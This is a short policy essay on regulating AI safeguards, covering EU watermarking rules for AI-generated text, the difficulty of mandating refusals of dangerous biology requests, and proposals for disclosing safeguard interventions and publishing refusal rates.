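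If the law requires every provider to adopt a safeguard, none gains an advantage by leaving it out. For example, the EU's marking rules for AI-generated content led Anthropic to watermark Claude's text. Anthropic says that it and 190 others signed a code of practice, which required it to mark the output of models released after 2 August. It must also provide a way to detect the mark, which it has begun offering to regulators, news organisations and other eligible groups. If every major provider marks its text, a customer who dislikes watermarks gains little by switching among them.

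Marking is an easy case for such a law because a well-designed watermark has little or no effect on most users, and a regulator can test whether it is there. A duty to refuse dangerous biology requests would require agreement on which requests are dangerous, and a rule written around today's filters could preserve their mistakes. The duty would also be harder on small companies, which have fewer customers to share the expense of building a classifier, and it would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

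Lawmakers could more safely start with rules that don't define which questions are allowed. They could require every provider to tell users when a safeguard has changed or replaced an answer, let them appeal to a person, and publish refusal rates by field alongside test results showing how well its safeguards work. A company that kept its safeguards would then lose less business to one that hid its refusals, and customers could see whether refusals fell because a filter got better or because it got weaker.
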